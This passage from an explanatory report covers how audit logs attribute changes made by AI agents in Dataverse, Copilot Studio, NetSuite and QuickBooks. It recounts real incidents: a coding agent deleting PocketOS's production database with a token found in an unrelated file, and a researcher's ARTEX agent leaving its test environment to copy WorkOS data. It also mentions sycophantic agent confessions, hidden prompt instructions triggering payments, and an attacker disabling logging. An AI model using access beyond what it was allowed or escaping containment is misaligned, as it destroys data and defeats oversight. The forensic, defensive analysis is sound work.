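2. An administrator opens the environment's settings, goes to the list of agents and adds this one. Dataverse now has an agent user for it.
3. The administrator chooses a security role. In the example, the role lets the agent read and update eligible leads and record the results of its outreach, but gives it no access to unrelated tables or sensitive fields.
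4. The agent starts work, and the audit trail attributes its changes to the agent user. Administrators can tell them from changes by a salesperson or an ordinary application.

Microsoft advises administrators to try operations that the role should forbid as well as those it should allow, and to check that the agent's actions appear in the audit trail.

The feature has stayed in preview past its planned release date. Microsoft (2026) announced a rollout from 4 May, but a later notice republished by itelio gives 30 June as the start of the preview. Microsoft's release plan scheduled general availability for June 2026, yet the post about the Sales Development Agent, dated 6 August, still describes a public preview and recommends starting outside production. This may have changed since, so a company should check the feature's status before relying on it for live records.

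Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, now creates an identity for every new agent, and administrators cannot opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. Microsoft's pages give conflicting start dates for this change, May and July 2026. Agents created before May might still use an older type of application identity, which companies have been able to migrate since 24 August. Investigators may need to search for both the old and new identifiers of a migrated agent.

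Copilot Studio also names the agent's owner as a "sponsor" of the agent's identity. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* gives traceability and accountability as reasons, but notes that some existing agents have no sponsor. The sponsor is a sensible person to ask about an unexpected edit, but may not have started the agent. The same is true of the creator named in HubSpot's history.

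Deleting an agent from Copilot Studio removes its identity from Entra, according to Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)*. An identifier in an old log may then no longer match any identity, like the one the ServiceNow user could not look up. KBY Technologies recommends exporting an agent's audit trail before deleting the agent.

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that it was extending Entra Agent ID to agents from Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, with the rollout due to finish in December. This should help companies keep a single list of their agents, but it does not add a column to Salesforce's case history.

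### Acting under its own account or for an employee

An agent user suits work that continues without an employee present. An agent can also use delegated access to act on behalf of a signed-in employee. It then has only the permissions that both it and the employee have.

Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, works through an example of delegated access for the security company Red Canary. In a test in May 2026, an agent named Agent001 sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" on behalf of a user. Three logs recorded different parts of the event:

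- The email log had the agent's identifier, the user's name, the recipient and the subject. Its network address belonged to Microsoft and did not show where the request had come from.
- The log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface that the agent used, had the original network address and showed that the request was to send an email.
- The sign-in log had the names of both the agent and the user, and the permissions in the access token.

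All three contained the same access token identifier, and the email and Graph logs also shared a request identifier. Graeber could therefore use identifiers to connect them, whereas an investigator in Salesforce often has to rely on times.

The sign-in log had no single field showing that the agent had acted on behalf of a user. Graeber inferred this from one field that identified the application as an agent and another that identified the user as "notAgentic". If the agent had used its own user account, the second field would have contained "agentIDuser". If an agent signs in without any user account, the entry appears in a separate log for applications.

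The table compares the logs for a change to a customer record in Dataverse. Some of the audit entries for delegated access are uncertain because Microsoft's column descriptions do not cover that case.

| | Agent under its own user account | Agent on behalf of an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Application in the sign-in log | The agent | The agent |
| User in the sign-in log | The agent's user account | The employee |
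| Changed By in the audit row | The agent user | Probably the employee |
| Calling User in the audit row | Empty, unless the agent impersonates someone | The agent's account, if Dataverse treats the request as impersonation |
| What may stay unknown | Who gave the agent the task, and who approved the change | Whether the employee asked for this change, and who approved it |

If Calling User is empty in the delegated case, the employee's own edits and the agent's may differ only in the "AI assisted" label. The sign-in log can show that the agent had a token, but not which edits under the employee's name the agent made with it. Agent001 signed in 20 seconds before it sent the email, and a single sign-in can cover many later requests.

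The Audit table has no column for the token or request identifier, so an investigator cannot follow the email example's chain into a Dataverse row. Microsoft also sends Dataverse audit events to Purview, its compliance portal, and that copy might contain more, but the email example does not show which fields a Dataverse event would have. A trial of agent users may not settle this either, because Microsoft sends activity logs to Purview only from production environments and recommends trying agent users outside production.

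The permission that lets an agent act for people has its own log entry. In Graeber's example, the entry names the user who granted the permission, but the permission applies to everyone in the organisation, so the entry cannot show which employees later used the agent.

### Unlogged changes to an agent's settings

An agent's behaviour depends on its configuration, including its instructions, tools and the people who can use it. Copilot Studio is supposed to log changes to these settings. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test by the monitoring company's security researchers, who created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it with other users and published it. After 24 hours, the log had an entry for the agent's creation but none for those four types of change.

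Datadog found the gap on 29 August 2025 and reported it to Microsoft on 2 September. Microsoft rated it "Important" and fixed the logging by 5 October. Datadog confirmed that all four types of change were then being logged. But in November, entries for changes to authentication and to conversation logging were missing again in Datadog's tests. Microsoft prepared another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two types of change was logged some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, and on 10 March Datadog wrote that the entries were still inconsistent.

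Datadog was mainly concerned about attackers. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the new version and then extracted data from it anonymously. The security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations.

The same gap affects an investigation into an agent's edits, even if nobody attacked the agent. If the agent required a login, one of the employees with access probably initiated the edits, but if someone had removed that requirement, anyone who found the agent could have done so. The investigator may also overlook an employee who had access if a sharing event is missing, or examine the wrong version of the agent if a publication event is missing.

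Suppose the wholesaler's agent normally changes payment terms only for customers with a signed agreement. On Tuesday, an employee edits its instructions to cover all wholesale customers and publishes them. The agent changes 2,600 records that night. On Thursday, the employee notices the mistake and restores the old instructions. The audit trail correctly names the agent as executor, but an investigator who tests the agent on Friday will find that it works correctly, and may wrongly blame the person who gave it the task.

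A gap also weakens the evidence from an empty log. Let p be the probability that someone changed the settings, before the investigator checks, and d the probability that the log records such a change. If there is no entry, and the log never invents one, Bayes' rule gives

P(change | no entry) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 20% and the log records every change, an empty log reduces the probability to zero. If the log records only half of all changes, an empty log reduces the probability to 11%. If the log records none, as in Datadog's first test, the probability stays at 20%.

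Even a complete list of events might not let an investigator reconstruct an earlier version of the agent. Microsoft's documentation lists fields for details of the updated properties, but does not specify that they contain the full instructions before and after each edit. A company can avoid this uncertainty by saving a timestamped copy of every version it publishes. Searches also need care because event names can differ between sources. One event appears in Microsoft's current list as BotAppInsightsUpdate, while Datadog searched for a longer name that begins with BotUpdateOperation.

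The conversation with the agent can be as important as its settings. Purview's audit entry for a conversation contains only an identifier for the transcript. A separate Purview tool tries to retrieve the text, but Microsoft excludes some channels from logging and lets administrators set the text's retention period to zero days. An investigator might therefore know which version of the agent ran but not what the employee asked it to do.

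### Deleted and expired audit records

Dataverse keeps audit rows forever by default. Administrators can set a shorter period, after which Dataverse deletes the rows in the background. Under a 30-day policy, the rows recording a wrong payment term could be deleted before a 60-day invoice falls due. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about changes to the policy. It states that a new period applies only to new rows, but also recommends using the Security page because that page can apply the policy to existing logs.

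Administrators can also delete rows by table or up to a chosen date, and anyone with the necessary permission can delete the whole history of a single record. Deleting a single record's history helps companies respond to customers who ask them to erase personal data. Dataverse deletes about 4 million rows an hour, so the wholesaler's 4,000 would take about four seconds. Dataverse records an "Audit Log Deletion" event, from which an investigator can tell that evidence is missing but can't recover the old and new values. Copies might survive in Purview if the company had sent them there and kept them.

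Companies pay to store audit rows, so they may delete them without trying to hide anything. Microsoft suggests deleting rows by table to reduce the cost, and gives the example of a Leads table that generates too many. The Sales Development Agent updates leads all day, so an administrator trying to save space could easily delete the history of the agent's work first.

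## NetSuite and QuickBooks Online: automated changes in accounting records

NetSuite normally keeps a record's change history as long as the record itself, so an administrator trying to save space can't lose the history of an agent's work as easily as in Dataverse. Each entry also shows how the change entered the system. But an edit from an AI client can have the same label as one from an ordinary program, and the separate log of AI requests goes back only three weeks. In QuickBooks Online, Intuit's accounting software for smaller businesses, the difficulty is that a bookkeeper can accept many suggested entries at once, so both the bookkeeper and the software have a part in the change.

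### What a system note records

NetSuite's change history consists of system notes. According to Oracle's *System Notes Overview*, each note includes the date and time, who made the change, the interface it came through, the type of change, the field, and the old and new values. No user, script or app can edit a note.

A note can also show the user's role, which is the set of permissions the user logged in with. One person can have several roles, such as one for entering bills and another for running reports. Oracle's *System Notes Terminology* lists the role as part of a note, and *Searching System Notes* lists it as a search filter.

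NetSuite has two versions of system notes, and a company may need both. Oracle's *System Notes and System Notes v2* compares them:

| | Original system notes | System notes v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Standard and custom records, and settings that affect the accounts | Certain types of record, but no general company settings |
| Layout | One note for each changed field | Changes grouped under actions such as create, update and delete |
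| After someone deletes the record | The notes disappear; for some types of record, a log keeps basic details and the name of whoever deleted it | The notes remain, with an entry for the deletion |

The last row matters when someone deletes a record to correct a mistake. Suppose an AI agent changes a supplier's bill from $1,200 to $12,000, and an employee notices and deletes the bill. With the original notes, both amounts disappear along with the bill. The deletion log may still show the employee's name, and an investigator who finds only that entry could easily suspect the wrong person. Version 2 keeps the record of the agent's edit after the bill is deleted.

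An investigator also needs the right permissions. According to Oracle's overview, a user with the ordinary notes permission sees only their own changes in a record's notes. A bookkeeper could therefore open an expense that an agent changed under a colleague's name and find no sign of the edit. The terminology page describes wider access, so searching as an administrator is safer.

A note can name the wrong author for reasons unrelated to AI. On the NetSuite Support Community, a customer reported that the notes showed the customer's user account as the author when NetSuite applied its own upgrades. The customer asked how to separate Oracle's changes from those of the company's administrators, and whether a dedicated system account would help. This is one customer's report, but it describes the same confusion that scripts caused when they led Klett to blame colleagues.

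### Nineteen contexts, none for AI

NetSuite has collected a change context since version 2014.2, and the notes on a record now display it in a column like the one Klett wanted. In March 2026, Oracle's *Available Context Values* listed 19 possible values:

| Route | Values |
|---|---|
| A person using NetSuite's screens | UI, Mobile, Bulk Processing, Mass Update |
| A file import | CSV |
| A script | Script, followed by one of nine types: Client, Mass Update, Portlet, RESTlet, Scheduled, SSP Application, Suitelet, User Event or Workflow Action |
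| An automated workflow | Workflow, Scheduled Workflow |
| A request in SOAP, an older format for communication between programs | SOAP Web Services |
| A customer's activity | Web Store, Campaign Response |

None of them is for AI. An agent's edit therefore had to appear under a label that NetSuite already used for something else.

A context also identifies what started a chain of changes more reliably than what made the later ones. NetSuite saves one context for each operation, such as saving a record, and copies it to the note for every field that changes as a result. In an example from Oracle's *Understanding the Context for Changes*, a user edits a record, which triggers a workflow that makes more changes. All the changes have the context UI, even though the user made only the first. If a scheduled workflow triggers a script, the script's changes appear as "Scheduled Workflow".

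The UI label is therefore weak evidence that a person chose a particular value. An investigator who finds three fields changed in the same second, all labelled UI, should check which workflows and scripts run when someone saves that type of record.

### An edit from Claude or ChatGPT

The NetSuite AI Connector Service is an MCP server that connects AI clients such as Claude and ChatGPT to a company's NetSuite account. According to Oracle's *NetSuite AI Connector Service FAQ*, these clients can create, read and update records, and run reports and searches. A company can also build its own tools for them.

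Suppose an employee in finance wants Claude to move an expense to a different account in the ledger. The edit takes these steps:

1. An administrator gives one of the employee's roles permission to use the connector. No one has this permission by default, and NetSuite does not allow connections with the Administrator role.
2. The employee logs in to NetSuite with that role and authorises Claude to act on the employee's behalf.
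3. The employee types the request. Claude selects the tool for updating records, and the client asks the employee for permission to use it.
4. NetSuite checks the role's permissions, saves the new account on the expense and writes a system note.

This is delegated access, so the name in the note is the employee's, as with Salesforce's hosted MCP servers.

The context is of limited use in showing that an agent was involved. One user reported on NetSuite Professionals, an online forum, that after they updated a customer record from Claude, the notes gave the context as RESTlet. A RESTlet is a script that runs when another program sends a request to its web address. The exchange dates from August 2025 or earlier, when the connector was new. In a separate thread on the forum, a user explained that the connector had no context of its own, which made its changes harder to separate from other changes.

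Many programs without any AI also use RESTlets. Another user in the first thread mentioned building an MCP server on RESTlets before Oracle announced the connector. The label could therefore mean Oracle's connector, a company's own MCP server, or a script that copies orders from an online shop.

Oracle may have changed the label since then. The connector's standard tools create and update records through REST Web Services, according to Oracle's *MCP Standard Tools SuiteApp*. The March list of contexts for system notes has no entry for REST Web Services, but Oracle's *Execution Context Types*, a list for people who write scripts and workflows, has separate entries for REST Web Services and RESTlet. According to Oracle's *Execution Contexts in System Notes*, the context column shows these execution contexts, so an edit from Claude might now appear under either label. In October 2026, the execution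 list still had no entry for AI or MCP.

By the same month, however, Oracle's *Viewing System Notes* referred to a separate help topic on identifying changes made using AI features. NetSuite users therefore have a way to find at least some of these changes, and the March list may be out of date. It is unclear whether "AI features" includes outside clients such as Claude or only the features built into NetSuite. Administrators can settle this for their company by editing a test record from each AI client and reading the resulting notes.

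### A role that only AI clients use

A user on the forum suggested a workaround that does not need a new context. System notes record the role, so a company can create a role only for AI clients and search for changes made under it.

For example, an administrator creates a role called "Finance AI" that can use the connector and edit expenses, then removes the connector permission from every other role. Employees then have to choose Finance AI when they connect Claude. Claude's edits appear under the employee's name with the Finance AI role, while the employee's own edits appear under the same name with the ordinary finance role.

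The Finance AI role helps distinguish AI changes from manual ones, which the shared account name did not. If employees never use the role for manual work, a note with that role is strong evidence that an AI client was responsible, because a manual edit would almost never produce one. If they sometimes use the role on screen, the evidence is weaker, although the context UI would help identify those edits.

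Oracle recommends separate roles mainly for security. *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies* warns that hidden instructions in a document can cause an agent to make payments or grant approvals that its user did not intend. A narrow role limits the damage. NetSuite's guide *How to Configure and Secure the NetSuite AI Connector Service* (2025) likewise recommends connector roles with fewer permissions than the employee's normal role. A company that follows this advice also gets a better audit trail, provided it uses the role only for AI.

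The role also covers some of the agent's indirect effects. If Claude uses a company's custom tool to change an expense, and that triggers a script that changes the tax code, the script runs under the connector's role, according to Oracle's *SuiteScript 2.1 Custom Tool Script Type Reference*. A search for Finance AI should therefore find both changes, but the investigator still has to work out which one Claude chose and which followed automatically. The search could miss changes made by a workflow that the company has set to run as an administrator.

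If all AI clients share one role, the role doesn't show whether a change came from Claude or ChatGPT. The administrator can create a role for each client, but must then make sure that employees choose the right one when they connect. Even separate roles don't distinguish between two tasks that an employee gave the same client on the same afternoon, because a role doesn't identify individual runs.

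### The connector's 21-day log

NetSuite also keeps an execution log of requests to the connector. Oracle's *Connect to the NetSuite AI Connector Service* lists the details logged for each request: date and time, duration, whether it succeeded, user's email address, response code, method and URL path. Each log belongs to an integration record, which is NetSuite's entry for a connected application.

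An investigator can use the log to confirm that an employee's AI client was active when an expense changed, but the log does not list the record, the field, or the old and new values. The URL path is unlikely to help much, because the client uses one address for a whole set of tools, so a request that reads an expense may look the same as one that edits it. To link a request to a change, the investigator has to compare the user and time in the log with those in the system notes, much as in Salesforce.

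An investigator may also have to search several logs. NetSuite creates an integration record for Claude after the first connection. Every new ChatGPT connection since 4 March 2026 has needed its own integration, because ChatGPT changed how it receives the reply when a user authorises it. If 12 employees have connected ChatGPT since then, their requests may be spread over 12 logs, which makes a search slower but each log more specific.

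Oracle keeps the connector log for 21 days in production accounts and seven days in sandboxes, which companies use for testing. On 31 December, the production log goes back only to about 10 December, and by late January it contains no requests from the old year. Auditors who choose journal entries from that year to test in February would find the system notes but no connector log to compare them with.

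NetSuite promises "full traceability" in its guide because it logs connector activity and ties it to the user's role. That promise is reasonable for changes made last week, and the role in the system notes remains useful for much longer. For a year-end audit, a company using NetSuite would have to copy the execution log at least every three weeks and keep the copies. But the copies could only support the system notes, since they would contain no accounting values.

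### QuickBooks Online and its Accounting Agent

The QuickBooks Online audit log lists events in a company's books, with the time and a user's name for each. A reader can open a transaction's history from its log entry and compare the versions. If someone moved a $400 expense from "Repairs" to "Equipment", the history can show the change and the name attached to it.

Intuit's Accounting Agent, introduced in 2025, helps categorise transactions and reconcile the books with the bank. When a payment arrives from the company's bank, the software can suggest an account for it, and a bookkeeper can accept the suggestion or choose another. A company should check whether its settings allow entries to post without a person accepting them, because those entries may lack approval.

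It is uncertain whose name the audit log gives to these changes. The same uncertainty applies to apps that connect to QuickBooks, and to work by an outside accounting firm. The possible answers would have different consequences for an investigation:

| Who or what makes the change | Names that the log might give | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts an entry itself | The agent, a general system name, or an employee | With a system name, whether the agent or another automation posted it |
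| A bookkeeper accepts suggestions in bulk | The bookkeeper, or a system name | With the bookkeeper's name, whether the bookkeeper or the software chose the account |
| A connected app writes to the books | The app, or the employee who connected it | With the employee's name, whether the employee was even at work |
| An accountant at an outside firm makes an edit | The individual accountant, or the firm | With the firm's name, which accountant made the edit |

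A company can resolve most of this in an afternoon by running a trial in a test company. A bookkeeper enters one small expense by hand, accepts a second as a single suggestion, and accepts a third as part of a batch. A connected app creates a fourth, and the outside accountant enters a fifth. If automatic posting is available, the agent posts a sixth. The bookkeeper then writes down the name beside each entry.

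The accountant should read the same log from the firm's side, because the client and the firm may see different names. It also helps to have one employee connect the app and another use it, so the test can show which of them the log identifies. Software companies change these labels without much notice, so the bookkeeper should date and keep the results and repeat the test occasionally.

### Accepting suggestions in bulk

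A log with one user column is poorly suited to bulk acceptance, in which the agent chooses the account for each expense, the bookkeeper accepts the whole batch, and the software posts the entries. Under the four questions, the bookkeeper is the approver, but a reader who sees the bookkeeper's name beside an entry will probably assume that the bookkeeper also chose the account. If the log shows only the agent or a system name, the reader won't know that a person approved the entry.

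NetSuite release 2026.2 adds separate "Matched By" and "Submitted By" details to its logs for bank reconciliation, the process of comparing the books with the bank's records. The details include the user or system, the date and the time. An investigator could therefore find that the system matched a payment and an employee submitted it. The release can also create a payment after someone accepts a match, so accepting a match can add a new record as well as mark an existing one as matched.

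Even separate names leave open how carefully the person checked the batch. Suppose the agent suggests accounts for 300 expenses and gets 60 of them wrong. The bookkeeper opens ten at random and accepts the rest if those ten are correct. The chance that all ten are correct is

(240 ÷ 300) × (239 ÷ 299) × … × (231 ÷ 291) ≈ 10%

The check would therefore find at least one mistake about 90% of the time. If only six of the 300 were wrong, the same calculation gives an 81% chance that the bookkeeper would check ten correct suggestions and accept all six mistakes with the rest. If a manager later finds the six errors, that doesn't mean the bookkeeper checked nothing.

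To judge the approval fairly, the manager needs the original suggestions, the size of the batch, and a record of which expenses the bookkeeper opened or corrected. Acceptance times can help a little. If 300 entries posted in two seconds, the bookkeeper accepted them as a group but may have spent an hour reading them first.

### An example: 300 expenses before month end

In a hypothetical example, 300 expenses start moving from "Repairs" to "Equipment" in a company's books at 18:05 on 29 October, two days before the month-end close. They average $400 each, or $120,000 in total. The company deducts repairs from that month's profit in full but spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Of the 300 expenses, 240 are equipment and 60 are repairs, so moving those 60 overstates October's profit by about $24,000, before any small depreciation charge for the first month.

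Suppose the company uses NetSuite and has a Finance AI role. The investigator opens the transaction audit trail, which shows system notes for many transactions at once, and looks for expenses that moved from Repairs to Equipment that evening. For a single expense, the History link beside the line can show when the account changed. The role and context can then help to separate the likely causes:

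| How the expenses moved | Role in the notes | Context |
|---|---|---|
| An employee edited them on screen | The ordinary finance role | UI |
| An employee imported a spreadsheet | The ordinary finance role | CSV |
| A scheduled script changed them | The role under which the script ran | Script (Scheduled) |
| Claude changed them through the connector | Finance AI | RESTlet in one user's test, but possibly different now |

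The notes show one employee's name, the Finance AI role and the context RESTlet. Since the company allows only AI clients to use that role, the investigator can conclude that an AI client made or triggered the changes. Before 19 November, the investigator can also use the execution log to confirm that this employee's client sent requests at the time. If the company had only one finance role and no special context for AI, the changes could equally have come from another program working through a RESTlet, and after 19 November the investigator could no longer use the execution log to check.

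The notes still do not contain the employee's instruction. The employee may have asked Claude to move "everything over $300", or may have asked it to move only equipment and got 60 wrong changes. The conversation in Claude is the best evidence of which happened, if the employee has kept it. It may also show whether the employee approved each change, approved the whole batch, or told the client to stop asking for approval.

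Suppose the same 300 changes happen in QuickBooks Online after the bookkeeper accepts them as a batch of suggestions. The audit log can show when each expense changed and what it looked like before. If the company's earlier test showed that bulk acceptance appears under the bookkeeper's name, that name could reflect either an approval or 300 manual edits. As in the wholesaler's case, the speed of the changes may rule out manual edits, but not a connected app that works under the same name.

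The two systems would answer the four questions as follows:

| Question | NetSuite, with an AI-only role | QuickBooks Online |
|---|---|---|
| Which login did the system recognise? | The employee's | The one beside the entry, if it is a user's name |
| What was the executor? | An AI client, or something it triggered | Clear only if the agent, the app and the bookkeeper appear under different names |
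| Who or what was the initiator? | Probably the employee, unless a schedule started the task | Uncertain without a record of what started the suggestions |
| Who was the approver? | Not in the system notes | Perhaps the bookkeeper, but the name alone does not prove a review |

As with the wholesaler's payment terms, restoring every old value in either system would also undo the 240 correct changes, so someone has to read the receipts. If the company closes its October books before the correction is made, it may also have to reopen the month or make the correction in November, which adds another set of changes to the history.

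## Three incidents investigated through tokens and access logs

The earlier examples of wrong payment terms and misfiled expenses were invented. In three real incidents in 2025 and 2026, investigators also had to find out who or what had used a token or an internal tool. Thieves exported customer records through the connection of Drift, a chat tool. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Another AI agent copied sales and support records from WorkOS, which sells login tools to software developers.

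Two of these incidents were bulk reads and one was a deletion. Attribution works the same way for edits, because programs that share a token appear under the same account name whether they read, change or delete records.

The change history records the old and new values when a tracked field is edited, but it doesn't record reads. To investigate a bulk read, a company needs access logs, which record the requests that people and programs send.

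### Salesloft Drift: a thief using the integration's account

Companies put Drift, a chat tool from the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to Salesforce with an access token. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from more than 700 organisations' Salesforce systems, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* (2025).

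Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) attributes the discovery to the company's security teams, who noticed unusual activity. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The advisory describes the problem as a compromise of the app's connection but does not say which log fields revealed the theft.

Google's threat researchers did explain this. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, told companies to examine the activity of the "Drift connection user", the account that the real chat tool also used. The account's name could not separate the two, so they listed other things to search for:

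| Log field | The real integration | The thief | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Drift connection user | Drift connection user | No |
| Application | Drift | Drift | No |
| Network address | The addresses Drift normally used | Rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | Yes, if the company knows the normal addresses or has a list of the thief's |
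| User agent, a label that a program sends to describe itself | Drift's usual label | Four labels on Google's list | Often |
| Text of the query | Whatever the chat tool needed | Counts of all accounts and cases, then bulk retrieval | Yes, if the company logged it |

These clues vary in strength. Google listed 20 network addresses, 18 of them Tor exit nodes, which a business integration has little reason to use. The other two belonged to Amazon and DigitalOcean, whose servers also host many legitimate programs. Two of the four user agents were ordinary labels for Python tools, so a company's own scripts might send them too. The sender also chooses the user agent, just as it chooses the client name in an MCP request.

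The query text can help identify the thief's requests and show what the thief took. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, says that Salesforce's query events show which record types and fields someone requested. But it tells companies to check the event monitoring logs "if enabled". Larsen and colleagues suggested asking Salesforce's support staff for the thief's queries.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reconstructed almost second by second the theft of data from its Salesforce system. At 22:14:08 on 12 August, someone logged in with Drift's credential from an Amazon IP address, and one second later requested a list of all record types. Over the next two days, further requests from the same address were for the structure of support cases, the number of accounts, contacts and users, and the API request limits.

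After nearly 48 hours without activity, the thief returned on 16 August and counted the support cases. The next day, the thief logged in from a DigitalOcean address, counted the cases again, exported their text in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. An investigator who searched only for the Amazon address used in the preparation would have missed the export.

The thief deleted the job, which hid the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the export from "residual logs". Larsen and colleagues also found that the deletions had not affected the logs. The thief had permission to delete a job but evidently not the separate record of requests.

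Cloudflare began responding to the theft on 23 August, when it was alerted by Salesforce and Salesloft rather than by its own logs. Those two companies could see unusual activity across many customers, while each customer could see only its own. Cloudflare's logs also did not show who the thief was. Google calls the thief UNC6395 and Cloudflare uses the name GRUB1, but neither company has publicly identified a person.

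Thieves have since used the same method. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes thefts through Gainsight's applications in November 2025 and through Klue, a market intelligence service, in June 2026. The Gainsight activity often appeared "indistinguishable from legitimate integration behavior" and caused no unusual sign-ins.

In the Klue case, the thief used the integration's own account. ReliaQuest's *Threat Spotlight Integration Abused in CRM Data Theft* identifies the thief's scripts by their Python user agent and by the volume and pacing of their queries, which continued for almost 24 hours. Datadog Security Labs found that Salesforce's API Total Usage log includes the network address but no user agent, so a company that kept only that log would have missed the Python user agent. The RestApi log includes both the address and the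 user agent.

Datadog Security Labs searches for this activity under EXTERNAL_APPLICATION, the client category for outside programs. Klue's legitimate requests presumably have the same category. This kind of change context can distinguish an outside program from an employee using Salesforce's screens, but it can't distinguish the integration from a thief using its token.

If the Drift thief had changed payment terms instead of copying cases, the company would have known exactly what had changed, but it would still have needed the network address or user agent to tell whether Drift or the thief had made the change.

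### PocketOS: one request and an agent's "confession"

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for the automotive trade. It did this with a single request, whereas the Drift thief sent enough requests for investigators to see a pattern.

*Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it encountered mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token with very broad permissions that it had found in an unrelated file.

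A hosting provider's log of such a request can establish the time, the operation, the volume, and the token or account. That is enough to rule out a hardware fault as the cause of the database loss. But these details don't show whether an AI agent sent the request, because a script or an employee who pasted the command into a terminal would have presented the same token.

The clues that helped in the Drift case are much weaker here. A single request has no rate or sequence to compare with normal activity. The network address might lead to a developer's computer, but a coding agent often runs on the same computer. The user agent might identify a command-line tool, but both the developer and the agent can use it.

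Even a descriptive token name could mislead an investigator. Suppose an employee created a token called "website-updates" for a publishing script, and an agent found the token and used it to delete a database. The provider's log might show "website-updates" beside the deletion, and the investigator would probably start with the publishing script.

The coding tool's session record, on the customer's side, is better evidence of who or what carried out the deletion than the provider's log. If the session record contains a deletion command and the provider logged the deletion a moment later, the two together are strong evidence that the agent did it. Crane's account includes the agent's task, the mismatched credentials and the file that held the token, none of which a provider could learn from the deletion request alone.

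The agent later produced a "confession". A language model generates this kind of explanation from the conversation so far, not from a stored record of why it chose the command. By then, the conversation may include the command, its result and an angry question from the user. The explanation may be correct, but another model that had deleted nothing could read the same conversation and write an equally convincing one.

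The wording of the question can also affect the answer. A user who asks, "Why did you ignore the rule against deleting data?" assumes that the agent had been given the rule and disregarded it. A model that tends to agree with users may answer as if that were true, even if its instructions never included the rule.

Bayes' rule shows how little such an admission may establish. Suppose an investigator considers two causes equally likely: the agent checked the volume but a misleading name made it look like test data, or it did not check at all. Suppose also that, when questioned, the agent would write "I guessed instead of checking" 80% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. These figures are invented. After reading the admission, the probability that the agent did not check is

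(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 53%

The admission raised the probability by only three percentage points. The distinction matters because the company would fix the first cause by renaming its volumes and the second by making the agent check before deleting anything.

An agent's confession is more useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that it found the token in a certain file, the session record should show it opening that file before the deletion. If it claims to have read a warning, the warning should appear in the text it received. If the agent records its reason before acting, as in Pingili's design for Salesforce, it can't adapt that reason to a bad outcome, although the reason may still be wrong.

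An agent's apology can also draw attention away from other causes. Someone gave the token broad permissions, and someone or something saved it in a file that the agent could read. The agent may have no information about either event. To investigate them, the company needs the record of the token's creation and the file's version history.

### WorkOS: a person's claim checked against the logs

WorkOS also received an admission, but from a person, and the company could test it. On 30 October 2026, a WorkOS employee noticed unusually high use of a company system. WorkOS traced a surge of CRM queries to an internal tool that its sales and customer-facing teams used to look up accounts. By then, the bulk retrieval had ended. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) points out that the company's monitoring had not flagged the retrieval.

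WorkOS found the tool through the high query volume, which did not show who was using it. The company cut off outside access and hired a forensics firm. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported that the investigation had identified an "AI-assisted offensive security framework", software that uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in systems. WorkOS therefore knew that AI was involved before anyone came forward, though it did not publish its evidence.

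Identifying the software did not show who was running it, since a criminal and a researcher can use the same program. The 2 November post placed the incident alongside reports of AI agents in real intrusions, so its readers probably suspected an attacker.

After reading the post, a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says the researcher had been running cybersecurity tests with a framework called ARTEX when the agent left its test environment. The researcher provided request details, timestamps and other traces of the activity. WorkOS's security team and the forensics firm compared these with the company's logs and confirmed the claim.

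This comparison was strong evidence because an impostor could not have copied the timestamps from WorkOS's post, which gave the date, 30 October, and the kinds of data involved, but not the times of individual requests. Someone guessing the exact second of one request that day would have a 1 in 86,400 chance of being right, and the researcher provided more than one timestamp. The PocketOS agent's confession was weaker evidence because the agent could have based it on the conversation in its context.

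The match showed that the researcher's agent had sent the requests. It could not show whether the researcher intended this, because the agent might send the same requests if someone deliberately aimed it at WorkOS. WorkOS's logs also could not show whether the researcher had deleted the copied data. WorkOS accepts that the requests were unintended and that the data was deleted, but the published evidence for both claims is the researcher's own account.

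| Question | What WorkOS knew on 2 November | What the researcher's evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| What was the executor? | An AI-assisted framework | The researcher's ARTEX agent |
| Who was the initiator? | Unknown | The researcher, who started the tests but reported that the contact with WorkOS was unintended |
| Was there an approver? | Nobody at WorkOS had authorised the access | Nobody, if the contact was unintended |

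Help Net Security notes that a malicious attacker would not have come forward. Like the Drift victims, WorkOS might then have been able to describe the software and its requests but not name the person behind them.

A company investigating edits by its own agents has an advantage because it can ask its employees. In the invented wholesaler's case, the administrator could tell staff that an agent had changed payment terms overnight and ask them to check their agent sessions, without revealing the exact times or customer numbers. If an employee then produced a session that matched both, the administrator could be much more confident that it was the right one.

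### Detection delay and log retention

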